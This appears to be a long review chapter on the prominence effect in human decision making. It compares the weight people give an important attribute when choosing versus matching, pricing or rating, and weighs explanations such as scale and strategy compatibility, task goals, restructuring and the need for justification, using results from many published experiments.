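The model has one prominent attribute and one secondary attribute, but most real decisions involve more. Medical researchers have compared two ways of measuring the weights of several attributes. In a discrete choice experiment, patients choose repeatedly between treatments or devices, and researchers infer the weights from those choices. In swing weighting, patients judge how much it would matter to move each attribute from its worst level to its best.

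*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* reports such a comparison for lung cancer patients in Belgium and Italy. Five-year survival received 59% to 63% of the total weight in choices, but 31% to 33% in swing weighting. Treating all the other attributes as a single secondary one gives a θ of about 0.3. This is only a rough parallel, because swing weighting is a different task from matching.

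With more attributes, the order of importance can change as well. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, diabetic patients considered seven attributes of glucose monitors. Cost and precision ranked first and second by both methods, but the information the device gives about glucose ranked last in choices and fourth in swing weighting. A single θ can't describe this change, because it can only lower the weights of the secondary attributes together.

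In choices, the most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important, compared with only 1.4 times in swing weighting. Some of the difference may arise because patients spread their points too evenly in swing weighting, where all the weights were between 12% and 17%. An equal split among the seven attributes would give each about 14%.

### A description without a cause

The model can include other ways of asking by giving each its own weight. Fischer and Hawkins found that people favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when choosing or judging how strongly they preferred an option. They did so least often when matching or stating an equivalent sum of money, and ratings fell in between. In the model, the secondary attribute therefore has its lowest weight in choice, a higher one in rating and the highest in matching. But the model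 would fit the reverse order just as easily, with θ above 1, so it doesn't explain the psychological reason for the order.

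## What is it about choosing that shifts the weights?

Choosing differs from matching in several ways. People who choose only pick an option, while people who match write a number, in the units of one attribute, to make the options equal. Psychologists have proposed a separate explanation based on each difference, and they test these explanations by changing one feature of the task while keeping the others the same.

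### The units of the answer

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, propose that an attribute gains weight when people have to answer in its units, an effect known as scale compatibility. The idea comes from engineering psychology. For example, four burners arranged in a square on a stove are easier to control with knobs arranged in a square than with knobs in a row. Similarly, someone who has to answer in dollars can use a dollar figure directly but must convert everything else, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes. Being asked for dollars may also draw a person's attention to the dollar figures.

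Slovic and colleagues first tested this on predictions, which don't involve preferences. They showed 77 Stanford students the 1986 market value in dollars and the 1987 profit rank of 12 large companies. Half predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by 1987 market value. Both groups had the same information about the same outcome, so their answers should have put the companies in the same order. But the 1986 dollar figure received 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and only 32% in the rank predictions. For example, Chevron had the higher value in 1986, but Dow Chemical had the better profit rank. On average, students who answered in dollars put Chevron ahead ($21.3 billion against $20.5 billion), while those who answered in ranks put Dow ahead (26th against 30th).

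People may produce this pattern by starting from the figure that is already in the right units and adjusting it too little. Slovic and colleagues tested this with another task, in which people predicted students' performance in a history course from a grade in one course and a class rank in another. People put the student with the better grade ahead 58% of the time when predicting a grade and 42% of the time when predicting a rank. Other people only picked which of two students would get the higher grade or the higher rank, so they had no number to adjust. They picked the student with the better grade 56% of the time when the question was about grades and 49% when it was about ranks. The gap shrank from 16 points to 7, which suggests that poor adjustment causes much of the effect but not all of it.

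Scale compatibility helps explain the best-known preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. One bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the other an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Most people choose the safer bet, but most also set a higher selling price on the riskier one. About half of them set prices that contradict their choices.

This looks like a prominence effect in which the chance of winning is the prominent attribute, but the gamble data of Slovic and colleagues show that the units people answer in also matter a great deal. If prominence were the only cause, the safer bet should do worse in matching than in choice whatever the units.

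| Task | Answers favouring the safer bet |
|---|---|
| Choice | 76% |
| Matching by filling in a chance of winning | 73% |
| Matching by filling in a payoff | 49% |

According to *The role of non-transparent matching methods in avoiding preference reversals*, by Sánchez Martínez, Pinto Prades and colleagues, Slovic and colleagues attributed the close agreement between 76% and 73% to two biases of about the same strength rather than to stable preferences. The chance of winning gains weight in choice because it is prominent, and in probability matching because people answer in probabilities.

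The two matching results for these gambles average 61%. If the units of the answer shift the share by the same amount in opposite directions, they account for roughly 12 of the 27 points between choice and payoff matching, and prominence could account for the other 15.

For prices, there is more direct evidence that the classic reversal mostly has a cause other than prominence. Selart cites later work by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that traced most reversals to overpricing of the riskier bet, meaning that people price it above the amount of cash they would take instead of it in a direct choice. The main distortion is therefore in the prices, not in the choice between the bets. In 2007, Butler and Loomes reversed the pattern by having people value each bet by stating an equally good chance of winning a larger prize. People tended to value the safer bet more highly but choose the riskier one,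 which is the opposite of what a prominence effect would produce.

But scale compatibility can't explain the traffic-safety problem. People who filled in a cost should have given cost more weight than the choosers did, while those who filled in a number of deaths should have given deaths more weight. The people who filled in deaths should therefore have favoured Program X, which saves more lives, at least as often as the choosers did. Yet only 4% of all the matching answers favoured it. If the four matching groups were about the same size, no more than about 8% of the people who filled in deaths favoured Program X, compared with two thirds of the choosers.

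### Picking an option or writing a number

Tversky and colleagues attributed the prominence effect to what Fischer and Hawkins later called strategy compatibility. A choice is a qualitative answer, because it shows which option is better but not by how much. A qualitative rule such as "take the program that saves more lives" is enough to produce it. Matching requires a number, which no such rule can produce, so people have to work out how much of one attribute makes up for the other. On this account, people value lives and money the same way in both tasks but use different methods to reach an answer.

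The account predicts that the effect will appear when people give qualitative answers and disappear when they give quantitative ones. Fischer and Hawkins found an order of tasks that mostly fits this prediction, with choice at one end and matching and pricing at the other. They also found that in decisions without risk, the difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks was much larger than any effect of the units.

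Ratings fell in between, although a rating is as much a number as a price is. Judgments of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices. Fischer and Hawkins count these judgments as qualitative, which is debatable because people must express a degree of preference.

Selart's review of research on how people search for information gives the account some support. Billings and Scherer found in 1988 that people looked up more information when they judged options than when they chose. But Westenberg and Koele found that people who had to reject options weighed one attribute against another more often than people who had to select them, even though both tasks are qualitative. So the form of the answer is not the only thing that affects the method people use.

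### Telling options apart or making them equal

Fischer, Carmon and colleagues offered another explanation in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*. They argue that people give the prominent attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Ranking two options is enough to tell them apart, and the prominent attribute provides a ranking. To make them equal, people have to trade one attribute against the other, which requires giving weight to both.

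The task-goal account and strategy compatibility make the same predictions about ordinary choice and ordinary matching, but they differ on choice-based matching, in which a person reaches an indifference point through a series of choices. Suppose Joan chooses between the interesting job at $60,000 and the duller one at $80,000. If she takes the duller job, the next question lowers its salary to $65,000. If she then takes the interesting job, the next question raises the duller job's salary again, and so on until the range is narrow. Every answer is a choice, so strategy compatibility predicts that interest will weigh as much as in any other choice. But Joan can easily see that the questions are narrowing the range around the salary that would make the jobs equally attractive to her. If she adopts the goal of finding that salary, the task-goal account predicts that she will weigh the attributes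 as she does in matching.

The researchers can also hide the goal by mixing several series of questions. Joan would answer one question about these jobs, then one about each of several other pairs, before returning to the jobs. If the task-goal account is right, her answers should then look like ordinary choices again.

In one of the three studies in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, salary was the prominent attribute and varied across the series of choices. Sánchez Martínez and colleagues report that study's results and compare them with the results of their own health experiment.

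| Option that the figures refer to | Direct choice | Matching by an open series of choices | Matching by a hidden series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on salary | 48% | 34% | 52% |
| Treatment more likely to work | 47% | 69% | 51% |

The salary results are hard to explain with either compatibility account. Strategy compatibility predicts no difference between the columns, because people only made choices. Scale compatibility predicts that salary will gain weight in the open series, where it is the attribute being varied, but salary lost weight. The task-goal account fits all three figures.

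One weakness is that 48% and 52% are both close to what random answers would produce. Questions are harder to keep track of when several series are mixed together, and careless answers could also have moved the share from 34% towards 50%.

### Hiding the goal in decisions about health

Sánchez Martínez and colleagues asked 250 students at the University of Murcia in Spain to imagine that they would die within days without treatment, and to choose between two treatments in each of two pairs. In one pair, the first treatment offered a 95% chance of living with extreme pain and some difficulty in washing, dressing and everyday activities. The second offered a 30% chance of living with moderate pain and some difficulty in everyday activities. The students also valued each treatment by choosing between it and a gamble that offered a given chance of full health and otherwise death.

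The researchers used five valuation methods, with 50 students for each. In three of them, the students could easily see that the questions belonged together. Two of these were series that narrowed the range step by step, and the third was a list of all the chances of full health. The other two methods hid the connection, one by mixing several series and the other by putting all the questions in random order. Every student did the tasks three times.

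Reversals became less common with practice, falling from 148 in the first round to 92 in the third. But in 54 of the 55 third-round reversals with the open methods, students chose the riskier treatment and put a higher value on the one more likely to work. With the hidden methods, 15 reversals went in that direction and 6 in the other. The results agree with those of the salary study in one respect, which is that hiding the goal brought matching close to choice.

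The results of the two studies differ in direction. If the chance of survival is the prominent attribute, the goal of making options equal should have reduced its weight, but its weight increased in the open series. Sánchez Martínez and colleagues attribute the increase to scale compatibility, because the students were in effect answering in probabilities. That explanation doesn't fit the salary study, in which the attribute being varied lost weight.

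Alternatively, the researchers may have been wrong about which attribute was prominent. They followed the usual assumption for gambles over money and did not ask the students. People facing a lifetime of extreme pain might care more about their state of health than about their chance of survival. The students favoured the treatment with the better state of health in 53% of the direct choices, 31% of the open matches and 49% of the hidden ones, which is what the task-goal account predicts if the state of health was the prominent attribute.

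### Reshaping the problem

Henry Montgomery proposed in 1983 that people who have to choose try to turn a conflict into an easy decision. They pick out a promising option and look for its disadvantages. If they find any, they play them down, play up the advantages, or find a way for the advantages to make up for them. They stop when the option seems at least as good as its rival in every respect that still matters. If people make the gap on the prominent attribute look wider and the gap on the secondary one look narrower, they will produce a prominence effect. On this account, people change how they see the options, whereas strategy compatibility requires only that they ignore some of the information.

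Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues (1990), in *Preference Judgments and Choice*, tested the idea with 80 students and eight problems. Each problem had two options that were about equally good, judging by ten other students' matching answers. One group chose between the options. The others rated each option from 0 to 100, seeing the pair either on the same page or on separate pages. Before answering, everyone rated from −6 to +6 how much each value, such as a given salary, helped or hindered what they wanted. Restructuring would widen the gaps between the two options in these ratings.

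| | Choice | Rating, same page | Rating, separate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers favouring the option better on the prominent attribute | 70% | 60% | 53% |
| Rated gap on the prominent attribute | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Rated gap on the secondary attribute | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

These figures exclude a problem about meals for a hungry person. The researchers had assumed portion size would matter most, but only 15% of choosers took the larger portion.

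Once Montgomery and colleagues controlled for the rated gaps, whether people were choosing or rating made no significant difference. They concluded that people had evaluated the information differently, as the restructuring account predicts. But the gap on the prominent attribute was almost as wide for people who rated the options on the same page as for those who chose. Seeing the options together, rather than having to choose, seems to have widened it. The choosers may also have decided before they rated the values, and then rated them to fit their choice.

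A second experiment weakened the restructuring account. In *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy*, Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994) gave 72 students sets of four options and had them either choose one or rate all four. Each set contained two options that a pilot group had matched, plus two slightly altered versions to discourage people from treating the rating task as a choice between two. On average, the matched option that was better on the prominent attribute came first in about 65% of choices and 64% of ratings, and the other matched option came first in about 17% and 21%.

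Some of the students thought aloud, and the recordings show that restructuring does happen. One problem was about books for a train ride, and the more interesting book was too short to last the journey. Many students said they could read it slowly or twice. Choosers gave an average of 5.9 arguments that favoured the prominent attribute in this way, compared with 3.1 for people who rated the options. But the prominence effect was equally strong in both groups, so restructuring can't be its only cause.

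The recordings also fit poorly with strategy compatibility. A person who followed a lexicographic rule would have little reason to discuss the secondary attribute. But when choosers talked about the attributes in general, they mentioned the secondary one slightly more often than the prominent one, on average 1.7 times per problem versus 1.5. However, people may talk about an attribute and then give it no weight.

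### Why would ratings show the effect?

Montgomery and colleagues then suggested that the important difference is between matching and other tasks. In matching, people have to use both gaps because they set one against the other, for example by saying how many hours of reading make up for a given loss of interest. In choice and rating, they can ignore the secondary attribute, so both tasks should show a prominence effect. Selart calls this explanation structure compatibility and prefers it to the others, although Montgomery and colleagues proposed it only after they had found the effect in ratings.

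Selart's later experiments gave it mixed support. In one, the effect still appeared when people accepted or rejected options one at a time. In another, people did the matching task in the same session as the choices or ratings, which should have encouraged them to keep both gaps in mind. The effect was somewhat weaker, but the difference was not reliable.

Two further experiments used medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief. The effect was weaker when the treatments differed only slightly, as structure compatibility predicts. It should have been stronger if restructuring is a way of settling close decisions. However, in the one experiment for which Selart describes this in detail, the size of the differences affected ratings but had little influence on choices, so the result is better evidence about rating than about choosing.

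The strength of the effect in ratings remains unclear. In the 1990 experiment, separate ratings showed almost no preference for the prominent attribute. When Montgomery and colleagues ran the task again with two new groups of 12 students, the option that was better on the prominent attribute was rated higher 71% of the time in separate ratings and 79% of the time in side-by-side ratings, but the difference was not significant. Unlike the new groups, the students in the 1990 experiment had rated the individual values first, which may have led them to pay more attention to the secondary attribute.

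All these results also depend on the matches made by the pilot groups, which had only 10 and 12 members. The researchers assumed that these matches made the two options equally good, so they compared ratings with an even split rather than directly with matching. If the pilot groups' answers gave the prominent attribute too little weight, choices and ratings would both have seemed to favour it.

### Attributes that are easy to compare

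Choice may also favour whatever people can compare most easily. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, had people judge which of two students would do better at college. Both students had a score for one attribute, such as skill in English. Each also had a score for an attribute on which the other had none, such as ability with numbers for one and the need to succeed for the other. People gave the shared attribute more weight, even when warned not to.

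This can't be the whole explanation of the prominence effect, because in the traffic problem and in Joan's decision both options have values on both attributes. People may still find some shared attributes easier to compare than others, and some hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who has never bought a tyre may struggle to judge whether 40,000 miles is a long life for one until they see another that lasts 60,000, though they can make some sense of its price on its own. Tread life should therefore gain weight when a buyer sees both tyres together.

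In *Attribute-Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) compared consumers' choices between products with their ratings of how likely they were to buy each one. Attributes that are easy to compare, such as price, had more influence on choices, while attributes that are harder to compare but more meaningful on their own, such as brand name, had more influence on ratings.

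For a buyer who cares more about brand than price, this is the reverse of a prominence effect, because choice favours the less important attribute. It suggests that an attribute can gain weight in choice even when people care more about another. In Slovic's experiments, by contrast, people usually chose by the attribute they had rated as more important, even when both attributes were equally easy to compare, as price and tread life were for tyre buyers.

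Ease of judgment can explain why choices differ from ratings or prices that people give to one option at a time. It is less able to explain why choices differ from matching, in which people see both options side by side, as choosers do, with only one value missing.

### When the comparison itself is hard

Shubatt and Yang turn ease of comparison into a formula. For options with several attributes, it divides the overall difference in value between the options by the sum of their differences on each attribute:

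ease of comparison = |U(x) − U(y)| ÷ Σ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

U is the overall value of an option, xₖ and yₖ are the two options' levels on attribute k, and βₖ is that attribute's weight. The result is 1 if one option is better on every attribute where they differ, and 0 if their advantages cancel out.

Judging by Joan's matching answers, the interesting job's advantage is worth $10,000 to her. If the duller job pays $15,000 more, the overall difference is $5,000 and the separate differences add up to $25,000, so the ease of comparison is 0.2 ($5,000 divided by $25,000). If the duller job pays $40,000 more, the ease of comparison is 0.6 ($30,000 divided by $50,000).

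In one experiment, people chose between phone plans for an imaginary customer and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan. The experimenters repeated some of the questions. People changed their answers about 5% of the time when one plan was better in almost every respect, and more than four times as often on the hardest comparisons. Differences in how much the cheaper plan saved did not explain the gap.

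The October 2026 version of the paper also extends the work on gambles to delayed payments. Most people chose smaller payments that came soon, such as $8.25 in 30 days, over larger ones that came much later, such as $27 in 750 days. When they named a sum today that was as good as each payment, they valued the later payments more. When they instead named the delay at which $27.50 would be as good as each payment, they valued the sooner payments more.

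Scale compatibility also implies that changing the units will change the answers. Shubatt and Yang add that some options are affected more than others because people find them harder to compare with the values on offer. They asked people how unsure they were of their valuations. People were 56% more unsure about the riskier gambles than the safer ones when they answered in money, but 16% less unsure when they answered in probabilities.

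The same reasoning offers another explanation of the health experiment. The students compared the treatment with a 95% chance of success with chances of full health between 10% and 90%. For the treatment with a 30% chance, the range was only 3% to 27%. An unsure student who settled near the middle would have valued the first treatment at about 50% and the second at about 15%. A Spanish survey's values for these states of health imply figures of 21% and 24%, which would put the second treatment slightly ahead. The list, which showed the whole range at once, also produced the largest gap between choices and valuations. In the first round, 31% of its users chose the treatment more likely to work, but 77% of their valuations favoured it. For one of the open series, the figures were 44% and 59%.

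Comparison complexity explains the prominence effect itself less well. In Shubatt and Yang's model, direct choices are noisy but unbiased, so at least some of the majority who chose Program X in the traffic problem must really have preferred it. Only 4% of the matching answers favoured X, so the model would have to attribute most of the gap to errors in matching.

A pull towards the middle of a price list is unlikely to have caused such errors, because the matching questions had no list. The errors would also have had to disadvantage the program that saves more lives, whether people filled in a cost or a number of deaths.

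## Does an attribute win because it is important or because it is easy to justify?

The compatibility and task-goal accounts explain the prominence effect by how a task is set up. Slovic's own explanation is about a motive. People who have to choose want to be able to defend their choice, and "it is better on what matters most" is an easy defence to give. The argument has three premises:

1. People who face a hard choice look for a reason to take one of the options. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, argue that people often construct reasons to resolve the conflict and to justify the choice to themselves and others.
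2. Being better on the more important attribute is a ready reason. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, points out that a buyer torn between two brands can say either that one attribute matters more or that weighing both favours one brand. Saying that one attribute matters more doesn't require any exact weights.
3. Matching doesn't call for a reason, because people only fill in a number.

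Without the premise about matching, the argument would explain why people favour the important attribute, but not why they favour it more in choice than in matching. This premise also has the least support. Slovic suggested it, but his experiments did not test it. It is doubtful when the answer is a sum of money, because someone who has to write down how much a road-safety program may cost could well wonder how to defend the figure.

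In this argument, an attribute's importance makes it easy to justify, which is why it wins. Simonson warns that explaining a choice by reasons can then add nothing. If someone buys a loaf because it tastes good, we can say that they like the taste or that taste is a good reason to buy bread, and the purchase looks the same either way.

### Two typists

In his fourth experiment, Slovic asked people to explain their choices. He told 11 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, all typists or people whose work depended on typists, to imagine hiring one of two candidates. Typist A was faster, even allowing for corrections. Typist B's pages were neater and better spaced. He asked them to assume that B's advantage in quality exactly offset A's advantage in speed. Ten of the 11 chose B. If they had chosen by tossing coins, ten or more would have picked B less than 1% of the time.

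Participants learned only after choosing that they would have to explain their choice. One wrote that other people "will see the quality but will not know the speed". Another said that neatness should not affect how people judge a manuscript but often does. A third expected proofreading to be more pleasant, and a fourth simply preferred quality to speed.

The remarks about what other people see and how they judge a manuscript fit the justification account because they concern an audience. But they are also ordinary reasons to think quality is useful, since an institute benefits when its reports look good. The remark about proofreading doesn't involve an audience.

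Some of these answers suggested that people had not accepted that the typists were equally good. Slovic therefore recorded interviews with six more employees, all typists, in which the interviewer objected whenever an interviewee tried to redefine the problem. One refused to choose and proposed tossing a coin, and the other five chose B.

In the interview Slovic presents as typical, the employee first doubted that B was much slower, then credited B with more intelligence and imagination. When the interviewer ruled this out, the employee said people see the finished product, not the effort behind it, and a manager in a hurry can always get more typists. The employee would not have tossed a coin, especially in a decision about people.

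This is the kind of restructuring that Montgomery described, because a slow typist is less of a problem if extra typists are always available. It is weaker evidence that a need for justification caused the choice. The employee agreed that choosing B would feel more comfortable in the long run only after the interviewer suggested it. Slovic also expected people to find quality more important, and quality was the attribute that others could see. Testing an important attribute that nobody else would notice, such as the accuracy of figures that no one checks, would have separated importance from visibility.

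Slovic cited a 1973 study by Birkin and Ford as a sign that ease of justification matters even when options are not tied. The study examined Zero Defects, a program to motivate workers to do each job right the first time. More than 12,000 firms adopted it. Its rationale was hard to argue with, but in many firms productivity fell, deadlines slipped and waste increased, and a high percentage of them dropped it. The managers may have followed an appealing reason and neglected everything else, or they may just have misjudged what the program would do.

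### Making people explain themselves

A more direct test is to vary whether people expect to have to justify their choices. Selart (1996), in *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice*, did this for the prominence effect, using medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief. Forty students first matched pairs of treatments, and their answers on average gave effectiveness 1.89 times the weight of pain relief. Selart then constructed pairs in which the more effective treatment should have been slightly less attractive. For example, a treatment that was 5 points better on effectiveness was about 10 points worse on pain relief.

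In one experiment, 80 other students chose between these treatments or rated them. Selart promised half of them that their answers would stay confidential. The other half expected their answers to appear in a booklet for class discussion and knew they would have to explain them. In every group, students favoured the more effective treatment more than half the time. Accountability had no reliable effect in this experiment or in two similar ones.

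The prominence effect therefore doesn't require an audience. It is less certain whether an audience strengthens it, because Selart's eight groups had only ten students each and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. The experiment also can't separate importance from ease of justification, because the more important attribute, effectiveness, is probably also easier to defend.

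Accountability does affect some other choices. In a study of the attraction effect, Simonson had 372 business students choose between products. Some were promised confidentiality, while others put their names on the forms and expected the class to evaluate their choices. The attraction effect occurs when an option becomes more popular because a clearly inferior version of it is added. For instance, a six-pack of beer at $2.80 looks better beside one of the same quality at $3.10. Being better than the inferior version is an easy reason to give, and it doesn't depend on which attribute matters more.

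Simonson found that among students whose answers were confidential, a product's share was on average about 24 percentage points higher when the inferior version resembled it than when the inferior version resembled its rival. Among accountable students, the difference was 41 points. An easy reason therefore had more influence when people expected scrutiny, but more than half of that influence remained when they did not.

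The students' choices between only two products are closer to the prominence effect. The better beer got 64% of confidential choices and 73% of accountable ones, and the car with the smoother ride got 33% and 44% against a more economical car. With about 60 students in each group, differences this size could easily arise by chance. The shares also combine students who cared more about price or fuel with those who cared more about quality, so they don't show whether accountability moved people towards or away from the attribute they cared about most.

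One of Simonson's results does suggest that defensibility has an independent influence. Adding an inferior version of either beer should give people an equally good reason to choose that beer. Yet accountability raised the better beer's share from 67% to 87% when the set included an inferior version of it, whereas the cheaper beer's share rose only from 42% to 44% when the set included an inferior version of that one. Simonson inferred that many students expected their classmates to think better of them for choosing quality.

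Avoiding criticism and having a good reason are slightly different aims. Simonson asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to various choices. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism but to be no easier to justify, perhaps because it isn't the best on any attribute. Someone who mainly fears criticism may therefore choose a compromise, even though there is a clearer reason to choose the option that is best on the prominent attribute.

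*Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) compared justifying a choice to others with justifying it to oneself. In the study, 242 business students chose either a job for themselves or a plant manager for a company. Some expected a graduate student to evaluate an essay about their decision, and others read a reminder that they might later regret the decision. Afterwards, all the students described how they had decided.

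| Group | Said they chose the option that was better on the more important attribute | Chose the option with an inferior version in the set |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 38% | 68% |
| Reminded of possible regret | 54% | 41% |
| Accountable to others | 60% | 76% |

Accountable students wrote much longer descriptions, which gave them more opportunity to mention any argument. Students who thought about regret did not write significantly more than those without instructions, but they still used the argument from importance more often, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They were also much less likely to favour the option that had an inferior version in the set. After careful thought, people therefore still seem to find the argument from importance convincing, but not the argument that an option is better than an inferior version.

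However, these students gave their reasons after choosing. The experiment shows only that they used the argument more often, not that they were more likely to choose by the attribute they cared about most.

Connolly and colleagues also cite a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which concluded that accountability has no effect on biases that arise only because people don't know a formal rule of decision making. Selart's result fits this conclusion, because few people know that their choices and matching answers should agree, and someone who does only one of the tasks can't see a discrepancy.

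### Useful goods and pleasurable ones

Okada (2005), in *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, argues that spending on pleasure is harder to justify than spending on useful things, because it makes people feel guilty and its benefits are hard to quantify. If people favour whatever is easier to justify, they should favour useful goods.

Okada tested this with 80 students, who considered a $50 restaurant certificate and a $50 grocery certificate in four sessions, three weeks apart. When they rated the certificates separately, the restaurant certificate scored higher, at 12.7 out of 18 against 11.2. When they chose between the two, 56% chose the grocery certificate. Of the 47 students who had rated the restaurant certificate higher, 19 chose the grocery certificate. Only 3 of the 19 students who had rated the grocery certificate higher chose the restaurant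 certificate.

In another session, Okada asked which certificate the students hoped a friend would choose for them. The students still saw the same options side by side, but they were no longer responsible for the decision. The share favouring groceries fell from 56% to 41%.

This is the best evidence that wanting to justify a choice, and not just the comparison itself, can change what people choose. But a 56% share is not significantly different from an even split, and people may prefer treats as gifts for reasons unrelated to justification.

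O'Donnell (2019), in *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, found the opposite pattern when comparing choices with prices. In each experiment, some people chose between a useful good and a pleasurable one, while others stated the most they would pay for each. The table shows six of the comparisons and excludes people who were indifferent. In the last two, participants received real goods and could spend real money.

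| Useful good | Pleasurable good | Choices favouring the useful good | Prices favouring the useful good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish bags | Ice cream | 28% | 86% |
| Toilet paper | Ice cream | 36% | 90% |
| Toaster | Cinema tickets | 43% | 79% |
| Granola bar | Chocolate bar | 52% | 81% |
| Hand sanitiser | Chocolate caramel | 56% | 71% |
| Toothpaste | Chocolate bar | 41% | 52% |

If useful goods are easier to defend, people gave less weight to how easily they could defend a good when choosing than when pricing. O'Donnell's explanation is that people choose everyday goods quickly, by how appealing they are, but have to think harder to set a price and may then consider whether the good is a sensible use of money.

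Two further results support this. When asked which of two goods they would pay more for, 82% of people picked a can opener over a bar of chocolate, but only 23% of people choosing between the two took the can opener. So a question about money favoured the useful good even when people didn't have to name a price. In another experiment, O'Donnell had some people write down a benefit of each good before they answered. This raised the share choosing rubbish bags over ice cream from 21% to 44% but barely changed prices, which favoured the bags 81% of the time without the exercise and 83% with it.

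Thinking of reasons thus seems to make people favour the useful good more, but they apparently think of few reasons when making an ordinary choice. This result is compatible with the justification account, because the account concerns hard choices and few people find it hard to choose ice cream. The idea that setting a price makes people ask whether they can defend the expense is harder to reconcile with the account, which holds that people most need a reason when they choose.

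Some of O'Donnell's gaps may have a simpler cause. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, asking people what they would pay makes them think of outside standards, such as the market prices of similar goods. In all five pairs for which O'Donnell lists shop prices, the useful good cost more, so people who answered with an estimate of the shop price would have seemed to prefer it. People are less likely to answer this way when they spend real money, and the gaps in the experiments that used real money were only 15 and 12 points.

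Okada's and O'Donnell's results are compatible, because Okada compared choices with ratings and O'Donnell compared choices with prices. Both patterns would occur if people felt little need to justify a rating, more need to justify a choice, and the most need to justify spending money. But that order would explain why people favour the safer bet less when pricing than when choosing, and why few favour Program X when they fill in its cost, only if people also found the riskier bet and the cheaper program easier to defend.

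### When the important attribute is not the easy one to defend

Joan is torn between the work she cares about and the salary she can defend to her partner, and other decisions involve similar conflicts. The table gives two invented examples and shows which attribute should get more weight in choice than in matching.

| Decision | If importance matters | If ease of justification matters |
|---|---|---|
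| A student cares most about the price of beer but expects classmates to admire quality. | Price | Quality |
| A patient cares most about pain relief, but relatives will ask which treatment works better. | Pain relief | Effectiveness |

None of the experiments above measured both importance and ease of justification for the same people and then compared their choices with their answers in a matching task. The closest evidence comes from moral judgments.

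*Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, of dilemmas between killing one person directly to save many others and killing one person indirectly to save only a few. Participants judged the direct killing better more often in matching than in choice. They therefore gave more weight to how the person dies, and less to the number of lives saved, when they chose. Someone who cares most about saving lives, but finds it easier to defend a refusal to kill directly, would show this pattern.

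Someone who holds the rule against direct killing as a sacred value, and so refuses to trade it for anything else, would do the same. They can follow the rule when choosing, but matching requires them to name a number that would make up for breaking it. This explanation doesn't assume that people have an audience or search for reasons. But someone who is willing to name a number isn't treating the rule as strictly sacred, so the explanation fits best if people are reluctant to make the trade and do so only when the question leaves no alternative.

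The same studies found a change in the other direction. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they rated each action on its own, but as better when they saw the actions together. Seeing both actions increased the influence of the number of lives saved. A general tendency to favour the more defensible attribute when comparing options can't explain both results.

Lemli and Landy found a similar complication across three studies with 500 participants. People who judged which of two treatments was more ethical gave effectiveness more weight, and quality of life less, in matching than in choice or rating. This is the reverse of a prominence effect if effectiveness is the prominent attribute, as it was in Selart's experiments. But Selart's students imagined choosing a treatment for themselves. When the question is about ethics, easing a patient's suffering may be easier to defend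 than a higher chance of recovery. If so, the result would favour ease of justification over importance.

### How much can justification explain?

The need to justify a choice to other people probably explains little of the prominence effect in these experiments. Selart found the effect even when answers were confidential, and the typists' employers chose quality before they knew anyone would ask for their reasons.

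People who answer in private may still want to justify their choice to themselves. Simonson cites the view that people adopt the standards others use and apply them to their own decisions, so they would still need a reason even if promised secrecy. This would make the justification account consistent with Selart's result, but it also makes the account harder to test. If people satisfy themselves by choosing the option that is better on the attribute they care about most, they will make the same choice as they would if only importance mattered.

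Recordings of people thinking aloud are ambiguous in the same way. Simonson had 21 graduate students talk while they made choices that included an inferior option. In 36 of 82 choices, they began by saying that one attribute was more important, and these choices usually took fewer words than the others. People would talk this way if importance gave them a ready reason, but also if they simply had a clear preference.

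Self-justification is therefore a plausible cause of the effect, but there is no good estimate of how much of the effect it explains. Researchers could get one by adapting Okada's question about a friend's choice. They could ask some people to choose between the two traffic-safety programs and ask others which program they hope the ministry will choose. If the wish to have a reason for one's own decision produces much of the effect, fewer people should hope for Program X than choose it, and the hopes should be closer than the choices to the matching results. If the two groups give the same answers, the cause is more likely to be the comparison between the programs or the importance of saving lives.

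## What makes an attribute prominent, and when does the effect fade?

In the traffic-safety problem, researchers can fairly safely assume that people consider lives more important than money. For most pairs of attributes, the prominent one is less obvious, and researchers have to identify it before testing whether choice favours it.

### How researchers identify the prominent attribute

The quickest method is to assume the answer, but this can go badly wrong, as it did in Montgomery and colleagues' problem about meals.

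Before the main experiments, Evangelidis asked separate groups of people which attribute mattered more. For two cars, 89% said fuel efficiency mattered more than ride quality, but for two televisions only 60% put picture quality ahead of price. If someone in the other 40% picks the cheaper television, they are choosing by the attribute that is prominent for them, yet this choice counts as evidence against the effect. Slovic's 100-point ratings avoid this problem because they identify the prominent attribute for each person.

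People's answers about importance may also depend on the options in front of them. When Evangelidis asked about a 500 GB hard drive at $57.89 and a 750 GB one at $61.99, 83% said that capacity mattered more than price. But the larger drive offers 50% more storage for 7% more money. Some people may have decided to buy it first, and then said capacity mattered more because they had chosen it.

Asking people to rate the importance of attributes can change their choice too. In *Does matching up features mess up job choice*, 216 students who were looking for work chose among three jobs. They preferred jobs with unique good features and shared bad ones over jobs with the reverse, but only when the information was in a simple format and they had not rated the attributes' importance first.

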